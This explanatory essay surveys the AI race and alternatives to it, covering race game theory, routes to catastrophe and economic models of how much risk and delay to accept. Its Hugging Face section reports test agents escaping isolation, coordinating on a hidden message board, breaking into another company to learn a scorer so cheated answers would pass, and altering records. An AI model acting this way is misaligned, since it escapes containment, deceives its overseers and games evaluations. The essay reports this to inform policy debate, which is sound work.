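# Alternatives to the AI race: proposals for building and releasing powerful AI so that people benefit and catastrophe is avoided

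## Why AI developers race and what an alternative has to decide

The AI race is the competition among companies, and increasingly among states, to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Models at or near the highest capability reached so far are called frontier models. The main developers are the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are some way behind. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, the processing power that the industry measures in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP).

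In four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Several developers are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as the standard. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

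### What each developer fears from slowing alone

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, his own included, to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Yet these executives already control their own research schedules, as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out, and at that time none of them had named a model that would arrive later. (Anthropic has since delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.)

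AI companies are reluctant to slow down partly for financial reasons. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic listed its shares in November. It had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of Loss of Control"). Governments worry more about their standing relative to other countries, and President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

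Developers who take the danger seriously also worry that if they hold back, somebody less careful will lead. Anthropic's answer is a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that responsible practice is possible and rivals copy it to win over recruits and customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that such a company also induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence. A company willing to slow down if the others did cannot simply arrange this with them, because safety pacts between competitors carry antitrust risk. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses that risk.

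### A race between two companies, in numbers

A small game shows why these fears produce a race even among people who would rather not have one. Its set-up resembles the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), where precautions cost time and money, teams share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed, and skipping precautions raises the chance of disaster. Suppose that two companies compete for a market worth 100, and that each picks a careful pace or a fast one. Two careful companies split the market evenly and run no risk. If only one goes fast, it takes 90 and leaves 10, with a 20 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out both. If both go fast they split the market again, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. Multiplying each company's share by the chance that no disaster happens gives the expected payoffs (the figures are illustrative):

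| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 8, B 72 |
| **A is fast** | A 72, B 8 | A 30, B 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 72 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 30 by going fast and 8 by being careful. A gains 22 by going fast in either case, and B's payoffs are the same, so both go fast and get 30 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Young (2025) warned in *Who's Driving?* that AGI development may become one.

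Any expected penalty above 22 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. If an audit catches a cheating developer 80 percent of the time, as Young assumes, the penalty itself has to exceed 27.5 when inspectors audit every company in every round, and 55 when they audit each company half the time.

In a single round, information about B's behavior doesn't change A's choice, because A does better by going fast even when it is certain that B is careful. Information starts to matter when the companies face this choice repeatedly and can see what the other did. A company that goes fast while its rival is careful gains 22 once; if its rival then races for good, it loses 20 in every later round. By the standard condition for repeated games, which Young also uses, restraint holds if each company values the next round at least (72 − 50)/(72 − 30), or about 0.52, as much as the present one.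 If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the figure rises to 0.72. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also found, using a much richer model, that the longer a firm can hide its internal capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. Embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company, have attracted interest because they could make such hiding harder. But the threat of later losses does not deter a company that expects its next model to win the contest for good, because it expects no later rounds.

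The outcome also depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent with one fast company and 75 percent with two, going fast against a careful rival yields 45, less than the 50 from restraint. Against a fast rival, going fast still beats being careful, by 12.5 to 5. Each company now wants to do whatever the other does, so both will stay careful if each has trustworthy evidence that the other is careful. Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern, in which only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and restraint are possible at intermediate risk, and racing is ruled out at high risk. Two executives may therefore disagree about slowing down only because they estimate the probability of disaster differently.

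*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from reaching powerful AI earlier but bear only part of the danger that their speed adds. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research effort, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one lab slows down, this achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. If every lab had to put a quarter of its compute into safety but faced no speed limit, the risk would still be 53.6 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race, so his figures illustrate the gap between a race and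 a rule but don't predict the outcome of either.

People seem to behave as these models assume, at least in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players choosing between safe and unsafe development respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or the state of the race. It found that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices.

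### Racing to the Precipice

Real developers can also choose how much precaution to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

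When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), where the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety. When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

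Armstrong and colleagues solved two more cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually raise the risk, and so does more enmity. Halving *e* lowers the 60 percent risk to 20 percent. Surprisingly, more information can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and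 skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

Fudenberg and Koh reach what appears to be the opposite conclusion, that capabilities should be visible, because the firms in their model can watch rivals, respond and slow down again. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Openness is therefore safer when developers have some way to respond to a rival who speeds up.

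### Three routes to catastrophe

The games represent disaster as a single number. Catastrophe in the strict sense is harm from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or permanent loss of control to AI or a small group. It could happen in three main ways.

Loss of control begins with a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Training rewards results, and a model can learn to get them in ways that nobody wanted. A more capable model is better able to escape correction. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems could also outnumber people, because they can copy themselves. If AI systems recursively improved themselves, developers would have less time to spot the fault. Some practitioners reject this picture. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, told TechRadar that the threat is fictional and draws attention away from the scams that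 AI already makes cheaper.

A person with bad aims can misuse a model that has no faults, as long as it complies with their requests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argues that the danger depends on which safeguards developers install and how well they test them. Most misuse would fall short of catastrophe, but an engineered pandemic might not, and a single group could start one.

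The third route is a seizure of power by a few company heads, officials or officers whose AI does what they ask. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and workers, who can refuse orders. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, which would remove that check. Rendall and colleagues cite some writers who think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, and others who expect countermeasures or espionage to erode any lead. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may go to war to prevent it, even if that expectation is mistaken.

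### The break-in at Hugging Face

For years, concern about losing control of AI rested mostly on argument. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running code.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in May, agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving files for one another in a shared software store. The agents came to use the store as a message board, and they found a way through the store to the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the board, and testing resumed.

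By July 8 the agents had a new board. Their test had 898 problems in exploiting software flaws, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported findings from the logs by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between July 11 and 13. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass the answers off as honest ones. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, and the break-in improved no scores.

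Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer and didn't trace the attack to its own agents until July 20.

The damage was limited, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were seeking power. They were pursuing a test result, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI gives its public products. Still, they escaped their containment, divided up the work and altered records of what they had done, and the company running them did not know for a week. The incident was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

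OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and Homeland Security Newswire counted it among the incidents behind the September calls to slow down. Support grew for pacing, which means deliberately controlling when developers build AI above a given capability, without necessarily stopping. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing.

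### Serving human wellbeing, and the decisions that follow

An alternative to the race has to make people better off as well as avoid catastrophe. Amodei's list of benefits ranges from medicine and science to poverty reduction and quality of life. Wellbeing here has at least four parts. Health is the easiest to measure, in years of healthy life. Income means what a household can buy, and averages mislead because an economy can grow while the people whose work AI replaces get poorer. Security is protection from violence and sudden ruin. The fourth part is a say over one's own life, which means being able to vote out a government, turn down a job or refuse a treatment, and have that decision take effect. If AI systems kept everyone healthy, rich and safe but nobody could change the arrangement, people would have the first three parts without the fourth. People disagree about whether that would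 be a good outcome or a form of catastrophe, and their disagreement affects almost every choice below.

An alternative must first decide how much risk to accept, because that sets the standard for everything else. A safety case, for example, is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level, so it is useless until someone sets that level. The second decision is what to build. A system that only predicts how proteins fold may deliver some of the health benefits without the dangers of an agent that acts on its own across every kind of task. The third decision is how fast to go, and Gan's figures suggest that this matters little unless the decision binds every leading developer.

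Somebody also has to decide who may use a powerful model once it is built. The options range from restricted deployment, which limits a model to chosen users, uses or functions, to open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Restricted deployment gives hospitals, banks and governments an adaptation window, which is the time they have to prepare between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. Rivals can shorten that window by distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

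The fifth decision is who owns the AI systems. Private shareholders, a state, a group of states or a cooperative would each answer the earlier questions differently, and the owner can revise those answers later. The sixth is whether people who own no part of AI share in the income from it, and whether they keep any influence once the economy no longer depends on their work.

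## Weighing the benefits of speed against the risk of catastrophe

Suppose launching a powerful AI system carries a one-time chance *p* of killing everyone. The future has value *V*₀ if people never launch it, and a higher value *V*₁ if they launch it and survive. With extinction valued at zero, launching has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *V*₁, which exceeds *V*₀ only if *p* is below 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁. A future worth twice as much therefore justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, and one worth 5 percent more justifies a risk of just under 5 percent.

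Nearly all the disagreement is about how to measure *V*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life. In the simplest model in his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the average person alive today has about 40 years left, and superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if life also became twice as good. Economists who apply the same rule to income instead of years can get a break-even risk below 3 percent.

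### What extra income is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He describes the value of a year of life with a formula that economists use widely:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here *c* is consumption per person, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant *ū* sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. When γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When γ is 2, it becomes *ū* − 1/*c*, so each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and *u* stays below *ū* however rich people become.

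Jones sets *ū* from the value that Americans put on their own lives, typically about $250,000 for a year of life, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 2, that factor of six makes *ū* equal to 7. A year of life is then worth 6 units today and 7 with unlimited wealth, so unlimited wealth raises that value by only a sixth.

In Jones's first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones openly says he made up both rates. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1 percent chance of losing that year then cancels out the 10 percent gain in consumption. That point always comes, since people put a higher value on their lives as they get richer. With γ at 1, it comes after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and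 have run a cumulative 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it comes after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57 percent and the cumulative risk is 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society should not start at all, for any value of γ that Jones tries.

His second model has a single risk at launch, so the break-even rule applies directly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes unlimited at once, and lifespans either stay the same or double from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are:

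| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | Unlimited wealth, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Unlimited wealth, double lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Lifespan matters so much because each extra year of life is worth as much as the last, whereas extra wealth can't raise the value of a year above a ceiling. With γ = 2, that ceiling is 7 units. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year for impatience and 1 percent for mortality, so if AI brings unlimited wealth, life is worth 7/0.02, or 350 units, in total. Without AI, life starts at 6 units a year and ordinary growth slowly moves it towards 7, for a total of 325. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the total with AI rises to 7/0.015, or about 467, and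 the break-even risk rises to 30.4 percent.

The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on money, unless γ is close to 1. Jones doubts that it is, because a γ of 1 or below implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth, and he finds that conclusion unappealing.

The formula also makes the acceptable risk depend on income. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times annual consumption for someone living on half the American average and 13 times for someone living on twice the average. The poorer person would keep the AI running even at an annual risk of 2 percent, because 2.5 is below the limit of 5 at that risk. The richer person would refuse at 1 percent, because 13 is above the limit of 10.

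### How long to wait

These calculations compare launching with never launching. Launching later is usually also an option, and it preserves most of the benefit. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The patient may do better by waiting for a more skilful surgeon, but could die of the disease in the meantime.

His model takes a person-affecting view, meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Before launch, each person has a constant yearly chance of dying, *m*₀, of 1 in 40. After a successful launch the chance drops to *m*₁, which is 1 in 1,400. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person can expect to live this many more years:

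(1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The left-hand term counts the years lived before launch. The other term multiplies the chance of still being alive at launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if the launch takes place as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). That threshold doesn't depend on how high the risk was at the start. In the table below, the threshold follows from Bostrom's formula and the waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

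| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each year's reduction is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent reduction lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. A short wait is enough when safety research progresses quickly. If it makes almost no progress, waiting achieves little, and the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 50 percent chance of extinction.

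Other assumptions change the delays. If people value each year 3 percent less than the year before, the distant centuries of extra life lose most of their value, and the wait with 50 percent risk and 1 percent progress rises from zero to 29 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait returns to zero. Aversion to risking one's life lengthens most delays, though not drastically at the moderate level Bostrom takes from health economics.

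Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress in safety. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, so he advises building AGI quickly and then taking time before deploying it. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, and 5 percent or less from then on. The best pause between building AGI and deploying it is nine months if the risk today is 20 percent, and 16 months if it is 50 percent.

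Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, testing shortens the pause by two years because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. He notes that tests help in these ways only if the people in charge will act on a failure.

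### Adopting a technology while its harms come to light

Bostrom treats launch as a single event, although he doubts it will happen that way. AI could instead spread through the economy one sector at a time, and society could watch for trouble along the way. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how fast it should spread. Disaster in their model means that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses and some of the sectors that adopted it can't stop using it, which is less severe than extinction. Their example is schools that could not get rid of chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students.

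In their numerical example, the chance that such a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If it is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without a disaster lowers that chance slightly. By their formula, it falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. If disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is between one and five times the sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years. On this path, no sector switches for the first 18 years, 3 percent of sectors use the new technology by year 20, and 29 percent do by year 30.

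If the new technology improves faster, by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that the damage in the model grows along with the technology's power. Another is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. The result depends on the damages being large, and in sectors where the harm would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

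In this model, private firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms that carry it. A tax at the same rate in every sector slows adoption everywhere but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars the most dangerous ones from adopting until a set date.

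Their most questionable assumption is that society learns about the harms at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans challenged this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He found that learning about harms only from real use generally favors faster adoption, because regulators then discover problems sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could teach society something but could also raise the risk. Which assumption fits depends on the harm. A hospital can withdraw a diagnostic tool after discovering that it makes mistakes, but nobody can learn from an extinction. Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in do provide some evidence.

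### What a year's delay costs the people now alive

The effect of a short delay can be worked out without any of this machinery. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes, which makes 62 million a year. In a world of roughly 8.3 billion people, that is 0.75 percent. Suppose that a successful launch would end all of those deaths at once and a failed one would kill everybody. Waiting a year then costs the lives of 0.75 percent of the people now alive, while each percentage point off the chance of extinction saves 1 percent of them on average. So a year's delay pays if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, even though AI would have ended every death in that year. (The exact threshold is a little lower, because a launch saves people only when it succeeds. If the risk starts at 10 percent, the threshold is 0.68 points.)

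Counting years of life gives the same answer here as counting lives, because everyone who is alive at a successful launch can expect the same long life.

Bostrom's model puts the loss from waiting at 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the 0.75 percent figure. He gets this by spreading the average person's 40 remaining years evenly, as if that person were as likely to die next year as in 30 years' time. But most deaths come late in life, and much of the world's population is young. The difference hardly matters for a delay of several decades, but it matters a great deal for a short one. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months and a launch at 19 percent risk. Replacing 2.5 percent with 0.75 percent gives a wait of about 11 years and a launch at 6 percent risk. The best wait would be somewhat shorter,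 since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still last years.

The threshold falls if the medical benefit is smaller. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile whenever it cut the risk by more than about 0.38 percentage points. The threshold falls further if less dangerous systems can provide some of the cures during the delay. In Bostrom's model, a medical breakthrough without AGI can lengthen the best pause from 16 months to more than six years, or to almost 15 years if people discount the future only slightly.

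Extra income raises the threshold a little. With γ at 2 in Jones's model, a year without unlimited wealth means losing 1 unit out of 350. That is as bad as another 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk, and would raise the threshold to about 1 percentage point.

A delay may also add very little safety. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and a year of research removes a twentieth of it. The risk falls by only half a percentage point, which is too little to justify waiting. If research instead removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year lowers it by a full point, but each later year lowers it by less. By the fourth year the reduction is 0.73 points, which is roughly break-even, so the best delay is three or four years. And if only the careful developers wait while a careless one catches up, a delay could make the launch more dangerous.

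Delaying AI leaves other dangers in place. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the threats that advanced AI might remove. The essay argues that as a delay continues, these threats grow and the danger from AI shrinks, until further waiting makes things worse. Its author thinks that point is decades away, not centuries. If such threats had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and a successful launch would remove them, the threshold for a year's delay would rise from 0.75 to 0.85 percentage points. Lesser disasters count in proportion to their death toll, so a 1 percent yearly chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity would add another 0.1 points.

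Some of these dangers come from AI itself. Bostrom points out that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war. If that doubled the death rate, the best pause in one of his scenarios would shrink from 16 months to under seven. It therefore matters how capable AI is when developers pause, as well as how long they pause.

### Probabilities that nobody has measured

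Both the break-even rule and the delay example need numbers that nobody has. In their calibration, Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of existential risk of about 10 percent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard extinction as almost certain if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Small differences can also matter. Raising the annual danger from 1 to 2 percent changes Jones's answer for γ = 1 from 40 years of AI to none. Mistakes are also easy to miss. When Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), an error in his code distorted the results on how long to pause. The corrected version finds pauses worthwhile in some cases.

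For a decision about delay, though, the size of the risk matters less than how much of it a year would remove. A pessimist who puts the risk at 90 percent and thinks a year of research would remove a hundredth of it expects the delay to reduce the risk by 0.9 percentage points. An optimist who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a year would remove a tenth of it expects a reduction of 1 point, so both should favor the delay. Two people who agree that the risk is 10 percent may still disagree about the delay if one of them thinks safety research has stalled. Setting any limit on risk, whether per launch or per month, requires evidence about how quickly research reduces the risk, and such evidence is much scarcer than guesses about the total risk.

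Uncertainty is some reason to wait, because people can end a delay next year but can't undo a launch that kills them. That reason is stronger if the delay produces evidence. If researchers spent a year testing a finished system, their results could change many minds, but a year in which nothing happened would leave people disagreeing as before.

### People who don't exist yet

The reasoning so far has counted only people now alive. If future generations count as well, extinction becomes much worse, because it also prevents all later lives. A year's delay would do future generations very little harm. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against other threats to humanity's existence. If only humanity's survival counts, the deaths of 0.75 percent of people each year no longer affect the calculation, and the threshold for a year's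 delay is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1 percent, a year's delay that cuts the risk from AI by 0.2 percentage points is worthwhile, although it would not be if only people now alive counted. Bostrom leaves this perspective out of his 2026 paper but notes that he had earlier found it could justify very long delays.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether future people should count this way. Most people would agree that a factory wrongs future people if it buries poison that will leak in 80 years. But those people will exist, whereas the people of the 22nd century never will if humanity dies out, and some philosophers think that nobody is wronged when a possible person is never born. Another objection is that there could be so many possible future people that, if each counted fully, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice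 by people now alive, including the sick who would die waiting.

Someone with a middle position might think that human extinction is twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because the future would be lost too. This would halve the threshold to about 0.38 points, so the answer changes even for someone who doesn't count the lives of trillions of possible people.

Jones found that caring more about the future can also raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, a much lower discount rate cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same. If AI doubles lifespans, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. But this calculation assumes that people would never get the longer lives without launching the AI. If a safer route would deliver the same medicine 20 years later, later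 generations would lose almost nothing by waiting, so the 91 percent limit is no reason to hurry.

### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

People stand to gain and lose different amounts from powerful AI, which a single number for humanity doesn't show. Bostrom argues that those who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one, while young, healthy and comfortable people can wait longer. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, shortens the best delay. He rejects the view that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would favor the young and lengthen the best delay considerably, but he argues that old age seems unattractive now because of the illness and loneliness that so often come with it.

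People's actual preferences don't follow age so neatly. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at the online forum LessWrong objected that counting life-years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom's paper partly addresses this. He thinks that concern for one's grandchildren, which is a reason to wait, and concern for one's parents, which is a reason to hurry, roughly cancel out.

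The wish that humanity survive is harder to include in these models. Jones concedes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because either way each person has a 10 percent chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, because the survivors of a disaster that kills one person in ten can raise children and rebuild. Anyone who gives weight to that difference will accept less risk than these models allow.

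The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient hears the odds and decides for himself, but launching a powerful AI would expose 8 billion people to the risk, most of whom nobody has asked. Because the developers who made the decision would get an unusually large share of the profit and glory, their willingness to take the risk is poor evidence that everybody else should.

Requiring everyone's agreement would not solve the problem, however, because people also die during a delay, and a cancer patient whom an earlier launch would have cured did not agree to wait. Whether a delay is justified depends largely on whether imposing a danger is worse than failing to remove one. Medicine generally treats it as worse, so a doctor who puts an untested drug in a city's water supply is judged more harshly than one who withholds it from a dying patient. On that view, a delay can be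 right even when it saves somewhat fewer people than die because of it. Someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will reject this distinction and keep the figure of 0.75 points.

The practical substitute for individual consent is a decision by people who answer to those at risk, such as an elected legislature. This substitute is imperfect, because American voters can't accept a risk on behalf of Nigerians, and neither children nor future people can vote. A fair procedure also wouldn't necessarily choose caution, since the old and the poor might vote for speed. The argument from consent is mainly about who should decide, and it counts against leaving the decision to a handful of company executives, whether they favor speed or caution.

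### The best case for speed

Someone can grant that the chance of extinction is as high as one in ten and still make a good argument for speed. Disease and old age are certain to kill about 62 million people a year, while the benefit of any given delay is a guess. Much of the important safety research may be impossible until researchers have the finished system, in which case five years of waiting beforehand could achieve less than five months of work afterwards. Delay does the most harm to people with the least money and the least time left to live. *Introducing Plan A* favors slowing AI down, but it calls preventing technological progress historically one of the worst bets a society can make. That record has to be weighed against the cases where caution helped.

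The argument is stronger when it accounts for how pauses can go wrong, and Bostrom lists many ways. A pause that comes too early may use up the public's patience before the dangerous moment arrives. A pause may also push work into military programs or to less scrupulous developers. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when it ends. Or the pause may never end, because the officials in charge keep finding reasons to extend it.

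The possibility that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh all the others. If AI would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, a permanent ban loses 97 percent of what a successful launch would give. A 5 percent chance of permanence is then about as bad as 4.9 percentage points of extinction risk, or more than six years of ordinary waiting. This result depends heavily on how much AI extends life. If AI brings only wealth, and γ is 2, a permanent ban loses 7 percent, and the same chance of permanence is equivalent to less than half a point of extinction risk.

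Bostrom favours moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it, though he does not offer this as a policy recommendation. The plan has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. Several of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year. In a close race, a developer that hurried to AGI would find its rivals arriving just as the most valuable safety work began, with no agreement to hold them back. Anyone who accepts the case for speed therefore has a reason to develop ways of stopping before they are needed.

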